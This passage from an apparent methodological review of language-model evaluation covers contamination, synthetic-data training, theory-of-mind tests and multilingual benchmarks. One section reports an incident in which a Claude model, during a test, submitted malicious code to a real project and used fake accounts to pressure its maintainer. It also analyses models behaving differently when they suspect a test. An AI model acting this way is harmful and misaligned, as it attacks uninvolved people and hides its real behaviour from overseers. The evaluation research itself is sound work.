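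The researchers saw little sign of contamination, since no version of the prompts was noticeably easier than the others. When the published wording does turn out to be easier, the experimenter should inspect the failed answers before concluding that the model memorised it. In the study by Długosz and colleagues, Llama-3-8B often returned an empty answer when the format of the worked examples changed, and a grading program would count each empty answer as a wrong answer to a mathematics problem.

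### Training small models on known data

An experimenter who trains a model from scratch knows exactly what data it was trained on. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on strings of letters and two operations. The first operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The second moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and to write out the intermediate string.

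The models wrote the whole answer correctly every time on combinations from the training data. When trained on three of the four possible combinations and tested on the fourth, they succeeded 0.01% of the time. Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five. Adding a tiny share (about 0.015%) of the missing combination to the training data was generally enough for the models to learn it quickly.

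One result shows why an experimenter should grade the reasoning trace as well as the answer. Models were trained to apply two operations in one order and tested on the other order. They got every answer right, because both orders give the same final string, but they got every trace wrong, because they carried out the steps in the order they had learned.

Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical bound. For errors measured from 0 to 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

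test error ≤ training error + 2Δ + √( log(1/δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of training examples and Δ is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. This is only an upper limit. With no overlap, it allows an error of 200%, which rules out nothing. A program that applied the two operations correctly would make no errors at any value of Δ. The bound therefore doesn't predict that a model will fail after a shift, and the case rests on the experiments.

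In two conditions of those experiments, the models were bound to fail because the test used an operation that had never occurred in training. They were trained only on letter strings, so nobody could have explained the operation to them, and a person in the same position would have failed too. The missing combination is a fairer test, but training on only two operations and three combinations does little to make a model treat the operations as separate.

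The main objection is that results from small models may not hold for large ones. Zhao and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters and found similar patterns at every size. They also fine-tuned two existing models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and saw the same trends. But Awadalla and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model less robust, so the results from the two existing models don't show how they would have behaved without fine-tuning. Leading models were trained on text about ciphers, programs and many other operations on text, and they can follow an explanation in the prompt. Their success on disguised planning problems and unfamiliar games is hard to reconcile with the idea that written reasoning works only close to the training data.

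The controlled experiments establish that training on too few combinations can cause this kind of failure, but they don't show whether it explains a particular failure of a large model. Open-weight models with published training data would allow an intermediate test. The experimenter would count how often each kind of problem occurs in the data and check whether accuracy rises with that count.

### From the test to use

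The data also shift when a model moves from testing to ordinary use. Test questions are usually complete and have one right answer, while users leave things out and change their minds. Experimenters can reduce this gap by making the test resemble the work the model will do. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, for example, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested models in the role of coding assistants inside an AI company.

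A harder problem arises if the model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested.

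That combination is difficult to interpret. Let q be the share of test runs that a model takes for a test, r₁ its rate of bad behaviour in those runs, and r₀ its rate when it takes the situation for real. The experimenter observes

observed rate = q r₁ + (1 − q) r₀

In an invented example, r₁ is 2% and r₀ is 10%. A model that recognises 60% of the tests misbehaves in 5.2% of them. A newer model with the same two rates that recognises 90% misbehaves in 2.8%. The observed rate has almost halved, but both models still misbehave 10% of the time in real use if they believe it is real.

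To check whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the experimenter can vary the signs of a test, such as placeholder names or an implausibly convenient password, while keeping the task the same. If behaviour changes with these signs, the test score is a poor estimate of behaviour in use. If it doesn't, the estimate is more credible, though the model may still be responding to signs that the experimenter did not vary. This design is better than discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it, or mention it without changing its behaviour. The discarded runs may also be those with the least realistic details.

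Test conditions can also make behaviour look worse than it would be in use. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. The attack rate under those conditions doesn't directly carry over to a product with its filters switched on.

Claims about ability are less affected when a model suspects it is being tested. If a validator accepts the model's plan, the model was able to produce it either way. A failure is less conclusive, because the model could have performed below its ability. Claims about what a model will do, and especially about what it will never do, depend much more on whether it behaves the same way when it believes the situation is real.

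## Theory-of-mind tests and the controls they need

The experimenter sets the right answer to a theory-of-mind question when writing the story, because no program can work out what a character believes in the way a validator can check a plan. The quality of the test therefore depends on the story and the comparison versions that go with it.

### The story, its questions and its match

Suppose John puts a book in a box and leaves the room. While he is out, Anna moves the book to a basket. Then John comes back. The experimenter can ask four questions:

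- Where will John look for the book? (In the box.)
- Where is the book now? (In the basket.)
- Where did John put it? (In the box.)
- Did John see Anna move it? (No.)

The question about where John will look tests theory of mind, and the other questions check whether the model has followed the story. If the model predicts that John will look in the basket and also answers that he saw the move, it has misread the text. If it answers that he missed the move but still predicts that he will look in the basket, it has the facts right but has drawn the wrong conclusion about John.

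In the matching true-belief story, John stays in the room and sees the move, so he will look in the basket. In another version, he is out, but Anna phones to tell him about the move. The table shows which location each of four ways of answering would give.

| How the model chooses | John is out | John watches | John is out, Anna phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out what John believes | Box | Basket | Basket |
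| Names the real location | Basket | Basket | Basket |
| Names the place where John put it | Box | Box | Box |
| Names the place where John last saw it | Box | Basket | Box |

A model that always names the place where John put the book would get full marks on a test with only false-belief stories. Adding true-belief stories exposes that rule, but not the heuristic that people look for things where they last saw them. Moore and colleagues point out that people can pass the classic task with this heuristic, without attributing any belief. This heuristic fails on the phone-call story. A longer rule could cover phone calls too, but a rule that handles seeing, being told and being lied to is hard to distinguish from tracking beliefs.

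### Matched stories on 41 models

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 41 open-weight models 192 matched stories, made from 12 scenarios with 16 versions each. The versions varied whether the character knew the object had been moved, whether the last sentence said "thinks" or "looks for", which location was mentioned first, and which was mentioned last. A model that always picks the first location mentioned, or always picks the last, would therefore score 50%.

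The models did not answer a question. Each passage stopped before the final word, and the researchers compared the probabilities of the two possible endings:

log odds = log p(original location) − log p(new location)

A model is sensitive to the character's knowledge if the log odds are higher when the character missed the move. After a Holm correction, 14 of the 41 models (34%) were sensitive. A sensitive model can still answer incorrectly. For example, a model with log odds of 3 in the false-belief story and 1 in the true-belief story favours the original location both times, which is wrong in the true-belief story. The models averaged 56.4% correct and the best reached 74.5%, compared with about 82.7% for people on the same passages.

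Trott and colleagues also asked how far the statistics of language could explain people's answers. If people relied only on the word patterns that a model learns, the model's log odds should predict their answers, and knowing whether the character saw the move should not improve the prediction. Knowing this improved the prediction a great deal for every model.

Changing the verb gave a different result. People chose the original location more often after "thinks" than after "looks for", even after controlling for what the character knew. Most models did too, and the human effect was near the middle of the models' range. Trott and colleagues suggest that "thinks" often goes with doubtful or false claims in ordinary text, so a reader could learn this bias from language alone. An experimenter who used "thinks" only in the false-belief stories would therefore overestimate a model's ability. Translators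 of these tests face the same problem because languages differ in their verbs for believing.

The claim that language statistics don't fully explain what people do is less secure than the result about the verb. It is based on models with up to about 32 billion parameters that had to answer immediately. Accuracy rose by about 8 points with each tenfold increase in size, so a larger model might explain more.

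### The dispute over altered stories

The argument about these tests began in 2023, when Michal Kosinski reported that an OpenAI model, davinci-003, solved 93% of his false-belief tasks. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) puts this at the level of a nine-year-old. Contamination was a worry because the classic stories and their answers are widely available online, as van Duijn and colleagues note. For the version published in 2024, an assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). The two ages come from different tests, so they don't mean that GPT-4 was weaker than davinci-003.

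Tomer Ullman replied in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one classic story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and believes the label because they can't see inside. Ullman altered such stories so that the person would no longer hold a false belief, for example by making the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 passed the original versions but often answered the altered ones as if nothing had changed.

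Strachan and colleagues (2024) then gave GPT-4 a broad set of established tests. It matched people on false beliefs and beat them on irony and other non-literal remarks. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, stress-tested models and found that small variations lowered their scores markedly. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) These findings are compatible, because a wide range of standard tests shows how many kinds of social question a model can answer, but not whether it would notice a changed detail in any of them.

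In *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) altered the stories systematically. They wrote seven basic stories and up to ten altered versions of each, then generated 16 variants per story, including controls in which the character knows the truth. Six open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 answered first directly and then after writing down the character's belief sentence by sentence.

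Llama 3 70B did best. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of right answers:

| Story | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Irrelevant details added | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Question about a different character | 13 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Known trickster supplies the information | 8 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Transparent container | 6 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
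| Character filled or labelled the container | 6 of 14 | 6 of 14 |
| Character can't interpret the label | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Changed preposition, such as "on" for "in" | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| All ten alterations | 71 of 122 | 81 of 122 |

The fall from a perfect score to 58% is too large to be chance, but the individual rows are too small to rank the alterations. Nickel and colleagues credit a model with "limited" robustness if it scores above 50% on at least five of the ten. A model that guessed between two answers would meet that threshold about a third of the time.

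Averaged over the six models, written reasoning raised accuracy on the trickster stories from 36% to 61%. But it lowered accuracy from 38% to 26% on stories where the character infers what is in a gift box from what her parents know about her tastes.

Newer models do much better. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on Ullman's principles, so the models could not have seen them, and gave half marks for partly right answers. On ten of the 14 items, Claude scored 10 with reasoning on and 7 with it off, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini scored 9, and GPT-5 scored 8.5. On the other four items, GPT-5 earned two half marks and every other model scored zero.

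In one of those four items, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is away. In its reasoning summary, Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. Apparently, the item was altered so that the flower lies in plain view and Adu would see it when he came in. De Haan and colleagues think these items are hard because the reader has to picture the scene. They attribute the general improvement to models finding the right answer more reliably, not to a new kind of reasoning about minds.

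The study used so few stories that its exact scores mean little. The newest model tested, GPT-5, dates from 2025, so the study doesn't show whether models released in 2026 still fail on the flower.

### A missing ability or an unusual text?

Ullman took the failures as evidence that the models had no theory of mind. On this reading, a model has learned the standard story and repeats its ending. Llama 3's results fit this reading well. Adding irrelevant details or asking about another character did not hurt its performance, so it could handle some departures from the familiar text. It failed mainly when the new detail changed what the character could know.

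The other explanation is that the stories are odd and the model misjudges what the writer means. Writers don't normally mention the label on a transparent bag of popcorn. Asking where Adu will "look for" a flower also suggests that he can't see it. A reader who assumes that each detail is there for a reason may well give the classic answer.

Some evidence supports this second reading. In one of de Haan and colleagues' stories, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. With reasoning off, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes. When asked only "Why?", it reversed its answer and explained that Jake had just put the toys there. It evidently had what it needed to answer correctly, though the question may also have hinted that its first answer was wrong. Nickel and colleagues found that written reasoning also lowered accuracy on many of their control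 questions, which don't require tracking a false belief.

To separate the two readings, the experimenter can ask further questions, such as whether the character can see what is inside the transparent bag. A wrong answer means the model has misunderstood the scene, while a right answer followed by a wrong one about the character's belief suggests a problem in reasoning about the character. Experimenters should also give the altered stories to people, because people got about one in six of Trott's much plainer passages wrong. Nickel and colleagues had no human results for their altered stories.

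Both explanations probably apply to the models of 2023 and 2024. The reasoning models' remaining failures look more like trouble with the physical scene, since they handled most of the alterations that change what a character knows.

### Testing for one model of minds

A system could also pass many story-based tests by using a separate set of heuristics for each kind of situation. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether GPT-4o's answers come from a single causal model, whether humanlike or not, in which beliefs and desires produce actions.

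In the first setting, a character stands beside a box, with a basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. The researchers asked GPT-4o which container he would open under all 243 combinations of contents, beliefs and tastes. Its answers agreed more closely with a program that predicts the choice from his beliefs, desires and effort than with versions that leave one of these out. This is modest evidence of coherence, because always answering "the box" would be right in 85% of cases.

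Each case also had a matching version set at a film festival, where one film starts in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both. A general model of minds should produce similar answers for matching cases, but the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings was only 0.48. The correlation was 0.78 for its inferences about beliefs and 0.18 for its inferences about desires.

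The two settings may not be as equivalent as Muchovej and colleagues assume. Someone who likes apples and dislikes oranges can take an apple from a mixed box, but someone who dislikes romance has to sit through the romantic half of a mixed film. A sensible person might therefore wait for the later film but not walk to the basket. The researchers compared GPT-4o with programs, not people, so part of the low correlation could reflect a sensible response to this difference.

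Their consistency test avoids this problem because it stays within one setting. It checks whether the model's predictions of actions match its inferences from actions. If a mental state m is independent of the other states n, Bayes' rule requires

P(m | action, n) ∝ P(action | m, n) × P(m)

Suppose a model assigns a 90% chance that a man will walk to the basket if he believes the box holds only fruit he dislikes, and a 10% chance if he believes otherwise. If the two beliefs were equally likely beforehand, seeing him walk to the basket should make the first one 90% likely. A model that assigns it 50% is not using the same theory to infer beliefs from actions as it uses to predict actions from beliefs.

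GPT-4o failed this test in both settings. It also fell short on a more lenient test, in which the inferred belief or desire only had to lead back to the observed action. These results are good evidence that GPT-4o lacks a single consistent model of minds, at least when it answers without a reasoning trace. The researchers tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

### Training on theory-of-mind tests

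If theory of mind is a general ability, training on one test should improve performance on others. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on three benchmarks. HiToM has template stories with nested beliefs, FANToM has conversations that people join and leave, and ExploreToM has stories designed to be difficult. They used a fourth benchmark, OpenToM, only for testing.

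| Trained on | HiToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.4% | 27.0% | 57.5% | 59.2% |
| HiToM | 82.9% | 18.5% | 56.9% | 59.9% |
| FANToM | 41.7% | 91.5% | 54.4% | 59.9% |
| ExploreToM | 37.1% | 14.5% | 85.1% | 60.0% |

The transfer measure defined earlier divides the gain from training on another task by the gain from training on the task itself. For a model trained on HiToM and tested on FANToM, it is (18.5 − 27.0) / (91.5 − 27.0), or −0.13. The measure is slightly negative for all six pairs, ranging from −0.02 to −0.19. Training on combinations of the benchmarks did not help much either, and OpenToM scores were between 56.9% and 61.8%.

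The trained model's improvement did not carry over even to a new question format within FANToM. Training raised its accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 27% to 91.5%, but it did no better than before when it had to list the characters who knew something. Because 27% is well below the 50% expected by chance, some of the gain may have come from learning to prefer the answer it used to reject.

The HiToM results are the clearest sign of a shortcut. A first-order question asks what Anna believes, a second-order question asks what Anna believes John believes, and so on. The untrained model did worse on the higher orders. After it was trained on the first three orders, its accuracy rose with difficulty, from 73.3% on first-order questions to 94.2% on fourth-order questions, which it had not been trained on. Sarangi and Salam think the model exploited regularities in the templates.

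This changes how one should read *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025), which interpreted similar success on untrained fourth-order questions as generalisation. In that paper, the score of a model with only half a billion parameters rose from 23.8% to 85.8%. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) found that spurious cues alone can raise accuracy on some theory-of-mind tasks to as much as 99%, so a high score after training may show only that the model learned to use those cues.

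The published version of the first study, *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* (2026), also reports some gains on untrained benchmarks, but they appear unpredictably during training and don't extend to other benchmarks. The title rightly limits the conclusion to small models, since a larger model might learn general belief tracking more easily than three separate sets of shortcuts.

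### Learning what someone wants in order to persuade them

In all these tests, the model observes other agents but does not interact with them. Nickel and colleagues describe an experiment by Riemer and colleagues in which models could reliably predict that an opponent in rock-paper-scissors would play rock again, yet struggled to adjust their own play. This suggests that a model can predict behaviour correctly and still have trouble acting on the prediction.

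The persuasion game by Moore and colleagues tests both together. There are three proposals with three effects each, and the target doesn't know four of these nine facts. Revealing only a particular two of those four would persuade the target to choose the player's proposal. If the player reveals nothing, the target keeps its first choice, and if the player reveals everything, it picks the remaining proposal. The player can't lie, and the target answers questions about what it knows and wants but volunteers nothing.

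When the target's knowledge and preferences were hidden, people outperformed o1-preview by 11 percentage points. When the game displayed them, o1-preview won 78% of games, far more than people did. The displayed condition is the control, which keeps the rules, the proposals and the choice of facts but removes the need to find out what the target thinks. The model's success there shows that it understood the game and could choose which facts to reveal when it knew the target's knowledge and preferences. Its difficulty in the hidden condition must therefore lie in getting that information from the target or in using it afterwards.

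People did no better in the displayed condition, so many of their failures probably came from choosing the wrong facts.

In the hidden condition of the later experiment with o3, people asked an average of 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts per game, while o3 asked 4.7 and revealed 5.3. Moore and colleagues conclude that people work from a causal model of the target's mind and o3 from learned associations. The counts also fit a language model that understands minds but starts arguing too early. To help distinguish these explanations, the experimenter could add an intermediate condition that tells the model to ask about everything the target knows and wants before revealing any facts. If the model then won, its earlier problem was not knowing to ask, whereas if it still lost, it could not use the answers.

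The scripted target matters as much as the hidden information. When people played the target, o3 won about half of the hidden games while asking an average of only 0.4 questions per game. The researchers calculated that the information o3 revealed would have persuaded the scripted target in only 2% of those games. Human targets volunteer what they want, and may accept a proposal if they have nothing to lose. A model can therefore be persuasive without working out what the other person believes.

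## Testing theory of mind in several languages

Most theory-of-mind tests for language models are in English. Even *Jev-ToM*, a benchmark from October 2026, covers only English. A model that can work out what people believe should do so in every language it reads well. An experimenter can test this by translating the test stories, but a lower score in the new language has at least five possible explanations.

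| Explanation | What goes wrong | What would help to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker comprehension | The model misreads the story | Questions about plain facts in the same language |
| Poor translation | The new text no longer supports the expected answer | Native speakers who answer the translated items |
| Cultural mismatch | The story relies on customs that texts in that language rarely mention | Versions with local customs |
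| Unequal contamination | The model has seen the English items but not the translations | Attempts to make the model reproduce items in each language |
| Reasoning about minds | The model follows the story but draws the wrong conclusion about a character | Belief scores that fall further than scores on equally hard fact questions |

### XToM

In *XToM*, Chan, Yim and colleagues (2026) translated 300 stories or dialogues from each of three English benchmarks into Chinese, German, French and Japanese. They posted the paper in June 2025 and published it at the ACL conference in July 2026. The benchmarks were FANToM, the conversations described earlier; ToMi, short template stories about objects that someone moves; and NegotiationToM, dialogues in which two campers divide up food, water and firewood. *XToM* has 15,115 questions across the five languages, including English. In a typical ToMi story,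 Person 2 leaves the room and Person 1 moves an onion from a bottle to the pantry. The fact question asks where the onion really is, and the belief question asks where Person 2 will look for it.

GPT-4o made the translations, and three native speakers of each language corrected them. The annotators also scored the translations with a standard formula:

quality = 100 × ( 1 − Σ (errors × severity × weight) / number of words )

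The usual pass mark is 90, but Chan and colleagues required 95. After correction, the translations' average scores ranged from 98.4 to almost 100. The same 12 people seem to have corrected and scored the translations, so these scores aren't fully independent.

The formula also has a weakness for this purpose, because it divides the penalty by the length of the text. If a serious error carries a 10-point penalty, it lowers the score of a 50-word story by 20 points but the score of a 650-word dialogue by only 1.5. A long dialogue could pass even if the translator had mistranslated the one sentence that shows who left the room. A stricter rule would also allow no errors in the words that determine the answer.

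In the preprint, Chan and colleagues say they replaced English names such as Sally with labels such as "Person 1" because names can affect a model's answers. They also tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o for contamination in each language. In two separate tests, each with 100 attempts, they asked the models for an example from each benchmark and gave them the start of an item to complete. No output matched FANToM or NegotiationToM. For ToMi, between 9 and 36 of the 100 requested examples matched, depending on the model and language.

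The table gives accuracy for prompts with no added request to reason step by step. Where it has two numbers, the first is for belief questions and the second for fact questions. In the negotiations, an answer counts as correct only if the model gets all three of a camper's priorities (high, medium and low) right.

| Source and model | English | Chinese | German | French | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
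| FANToM, DeepSeek-R1 | 75.5 / 93.3 | 84.3 / 96.0 | 83.0 / 95.7 | 82.1 / 96.0 | 82.7 / 97.3 |
| FANToM, GPT-4o | 54.1 / 89.7 | 48.4 / 89.7 | 46.9 / 90.3 | 56.9 / 87.7 | 59.4 / 91.7 |
| FANToM, Llama 3.3 70B | 58.8 / 95.0 | 55.3 / 84.3 | 48.4 / 90.7 | 53.1 / 89.0 | 42.1 / 91.7 |
| ToMi, DeepSeek-R1 | 94.2 / 99.7 | 86.5 / 100 | 97.1 / 98.7 | 96.3 / 100 | 76.1 / 100 |
| ToMi, GPT-4o | 94.2 / 100 | 83.3 / 100 | 90.5 / 98.7 | 88.2 / 99.7 | 90.2 / 100 |
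| ToMi, Llama 3.3 70B | 96.8 / 100 | 68.6 / 99.7 | 87.3 / 96.3 | 89.1 / 99.3 | 68.9 / 98.0 |
| NegotiationToM, DeepSeek-R1 | 62.8 | 52.6 | 57.3 | 52.2 | 52.0 |
| NegotiationToM, GPT-4o | 51.7 | 40.4 | 52.8 | 47.0 | 44.2 |
| NegotiationToM, Llama 3.3 70B | 41.5 | 42.0 | 47.5 | 32.0 | 28.5 |

Chan and colleagues conclude that models understand all five languages well but can't reason robustly about minds across them.

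### How much of the gap is real?

FANToM has 318 belief questions in each language. If two scores are near 50%, their difference has a standard error of about 4 points, so it has to exceed 7.8 points to be significant. None of GPT-4o's scores on these conversations differs from its English score by that much, but Llama's drop of 16.7 points in Japanese is clearly significant. On ToMi, all three models did significantly worse in Chinese than in English, by 8 to 28 points. A paired analysis of the individual questions would be more precise, but the published averages aren't enough for one. With ten models, four languages and three sources, there are 120 comparisons with English, and about six would look significant by chance.

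Some of the gaps are therefore real, but they are not consistent across tasks. English was DeepSeek-R1's worst language on the conversations and its best on the negotiations. A general weakness in reasoning about minds in one language would not produce that pattern. The conversation result also depended on the prompt. When the researchers added "let's think step by step", DeepSeek-R1 scored between 65% and 67% in every language.

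The language of the instructions also affected Llama's score on the Japanese ToMi stories. The score rose from 68.9% to 81.3% when the instructions were in English instead of Japanese and the stories stayed the same. This closed almost half of the gap to its English score.

Contamination probably does not explain the low Chinese scores on ToMi. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o produced matching examples about as often in Chinese (33 and 34 times) as in English (30 and 36 times). A model that has memorized a story in English can apparently reproduce it in another language.

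The FANToM questions offer two answers, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-3.5 scored well below that, with 10.4% in English and 20.1% in Japanese. The Japanese score is about twice the English one, but this doesn't mean that the model was twice as good at theory of mind in Japanese, because it chose the wrong answer most of the time in both languages.

The same problem affects two of the paper's other findings. Chan and colleagues report that models with higher fact scores gave more consistent answers across languages (a correlation of 0.89), while belief scores and consistency showed almost no correlation (−0.08). But a model that is wrong 90% of the time in every language is about as consistent as one that is right 90% of the time, so there was little reason to expect a correlation.

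They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on belief questions in one language and tested it in the others. Training in English raised its Chinese score from 30.8% to 48.7%, and training in Chinese raised it to 49.7%. By the earlier transfer measure, English training gave 95% of the benefit of training in Chinese. However, all of this model's scores after training were between 43% and 53%, about what guessing would give. The training may only have removed its tendency to choose the wrong answer, without teaching it anything about beliefs.

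The published tables also appear to contain a few errors. Without step-by-step prompting, Qwen3-235B has exactly the same six FANToM scores in English and Chinese. With step-by-step prompting, Qwen2.5-7B scores 85.8% on the belief questions in Chinese but 31.4% in English. Qwen2.5-72B, which is ten times larger, scores only 55.0% on them in Chinese.

### Automatic translation and added culture

XToM's languages all have large amounts of training text. *Multi-ToM* (Sadhu, Khan and colleagues, 2024) includes Arabic, Hindi and Bangla as well as English, French, Russian and Chinese. It uses 502 questions from ToMBench, a broad benchmark of social reasoning. GPT-4 translated the questions, and GPT-3.5 checked the translations and revised those it found faulty. The researchers then translated many of them back into English with Google Translate to check whether the meaning had been preserved.

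They also made a second version of each item with details from the relevant culture. They used Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 to add these details before translation, because the stories were easier to check in English. The table gives accuracy on the false-belief questions.

| Model and version | English | Chinese | French | Russian | Arabic | Hindi | Bangla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 88.9 | 88.0 | 86.1 | 81.5 | 73.1 | 69.4 | 68.5 |
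| GPT-4o, cultural | 86.1 | 72.2 | 76.9 | 73.1 | 68.5 | 70.4 | 59.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.4 | 81.5 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 75.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cultural | 82.4 | 71.3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 80.6 | 81.5 | 76.9 |

With direct translation, both models did best in English and worst in Bangla. Sadhu and colleagues attribute such differences to the amount of text available in each language. The 108 false-belief questions come from only 18 stories, so they provide less evidence than 108 independent questions would. With six questions per story and a correlation of 0.2 between questions from the same story, the design effect is 2. After this adjustment, GPT-4o's 20.4-point gap between English and Bangla has an interval of about 5 to 35 points, and Claude's 12.1-point gap is no longer significant.

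Adding cultural detail lowered GPT-4o's scores in six of the seven languages but raised Claude's in five. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of cultural detail. The prompt for the direct translations already told GPT-4 to adapt place names, festivals and toys to the target language, so both versions contained some local culture. The cultural versions were also often longer. Sadhu and colleagues suspected that English scores fell because the extra details distracted the models. A control version with as many added details, but no cultural ones, would test that explanation.

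A faulty translation can look like a language effect. On ToMBench's ambiguous stories, Claude scored 83.3% in English but 38.9% in direct French translation. The English stories averaged 152 words and the direct translations 82, although French translations in the rest of the data set were usually longer than the originals. The cultural French versions averaged 163 words, and Claude scored 75.0% on them. The direct translations had probably lost part of their text. Comparing the lengths before running a model would have exposed the problem.

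Translation can do harm even when nothing is missing, and both benchmarks translated in only one direction. An experimenter can estimate the cost by having native speakers write half of the items in language L and then translating each half into the other language. Let g be the advantage of English without any translation, and t the number of points that translation costs. Then

English lead on items written in English = g + t

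English lead on items written in L = g − t

If these leads are 12 and 4 points, g is 8 and t is 4. This assumes that translation lowers scores by the same amount in both directions. Because each item is compared only with its own translation, the two halves don't have to be equally hard.

Items written in L would also reduce the dependence on American and European settings. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) criticises all the major theory-of-mind benchmarks for being culturally uniform. ToMBench exists in English and Chinese, but it mostly tests reasoning that should not vary between cultures. The Multi-ToM results for languages with little training text come from models from 2024 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to current models.

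### Separating comprehension from belief reasoning

Models may understand some languages less well than others, and English need not be the best. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, question the common assumption that it is. To allow for such differences, the experimenter can compare how far belief accuracy B falls below fact accuracy F in each language:

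D_L = (B_L − F_L) − (B_English − F_English)

Suppose a model scores 80% on belief questions and 90% on fact questions in English, and 60% and 85% in language L. Then D_L = (60 − 85) − (80 − 90) = −15. Belief accuracy is 20 points lower in L than in English, but fact accuracy is also 5 points lower, so weaker comprehension could explain 5 of the 20 points.

Subtracting the change in fact score from the change in belief score, which gives D, alters some of the conclusions on the FANToM conversations. Llama scored 3.5 points lower on beliefs in Chinese than in English, but its fact score fell by 10.7 points, so D is +7.2. In Japanese D is −13.4, with an interval of roughly −22 to −5, so weaker comprehension of plain facts doesn't explain the drop in belief score. DeepSeek-R1's lead of 8.8 points in Chinese shrinks to 6.1, which is within sampling error.

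The subtraction fails when the fact questions are too easy. Suppose a model finds everything harder in language L to exactly the same degree, so that the log-odds of a right answer fall by 1 for both kinds of question:

| | English | Language L | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact questions | 99.0% | 97.3% | −1.7 |
| Belief questions | 80.0% | 59.5% | −20.5 |
| Belief minus fact | −19.0 | −37.8 | −18.8 |

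D is −18.8, even though belief reasoning suffered no more than anything else. When accuracy is near 100%, a large loss of comprehension lowers it by only a point or two. On ToMi, GPT-4o answered every fact question correctly in both English and Chinese, so D equals the raw 11-point difference in belief accuracy.

Computing D in log-odds would give zero in this example, but it fails for a score of 100%, where the log-odds are infinite. It also assumes that difficulty acts on the log-odds, which nobody has established for these tests. A better solution is to ask harder fact questions. In the onion story, "Who was in the bedroom when Person 1 moved the onion?" requires the model to keep track of who comes and goes, but not of what they believe. The experimenter would choose fact questions that the model answers correctly in English about as often as the belief questions.

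Harder fact questions would also improve the error analysis in XToM. When a model answers the fact question correctly but the belief question incorrectly, Chan and colleagues classify the mistake as an error of reasoning about minds. Most errors were of this type. But a model can tell where the onion is from the last sentence of the story alone, so its wrong answer about the belief may come from having missed that Person 2 left.

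### Is a translated item equally hard?

Comparing scores across languages assumes measurement invariance, which means that equally able respondents have the same chance of answering an item correctly in every language. In the notation of item response theory, with ability θ and difficulty b, the chance that respondent i answers item j correctly in language L is

p = σ(θ_i − b_j − s_jL)

where s_jL is the difficulty that the item gains in that language. Invariance requires s_jL to be zero for every item.

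An experimenter can detect a translation that makes some items harder than others. But if a translation makes every item harder by the same amount, the scores look the same as if the model were less able in that language. Telling these apart requires evidence other than model scores. One option is to randomly assign fluent bilingual people to the two versions of the test. Since the groups are equally able on average, a difference in their scores suggests that one version is harder. Models may still have trouble with wording that people find easy.

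The Chinese version of ToMi probably doesn't measure the same thing as the English version. GPT-4o's accuracy on first-order questions, which ask where a person will look for an object, was 96.0% in English and 68.3% in Chinese. Its accuracy on second-order questions hardly changed (93.3% and 91.5%). DeepSeek-R1 got every second-order question right in Chinese but only 61.8% of the first-order ones. If the models were generally less able in Chinese, they should also have done worse on second-order questions, which are normally harder. Nine of the ten models did worse on first-order questions in Chinese, so the problem is more likely to be in those questions than in one model. Perhaps the models took the Chinese question to ask where the person should go to get the object. Chinese speakers could check whether that reading is natural.

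Even children don't pass theory of mind tasks in the same order everywhere. According to *Culturally constituted universals*, children in China, Iran and Turkey understand that someone can lack knowledge before they understand that two people can hold different beliefs. Children in Australia and the United States usually learn these in the opposite order.

### Words that mark a belief as false

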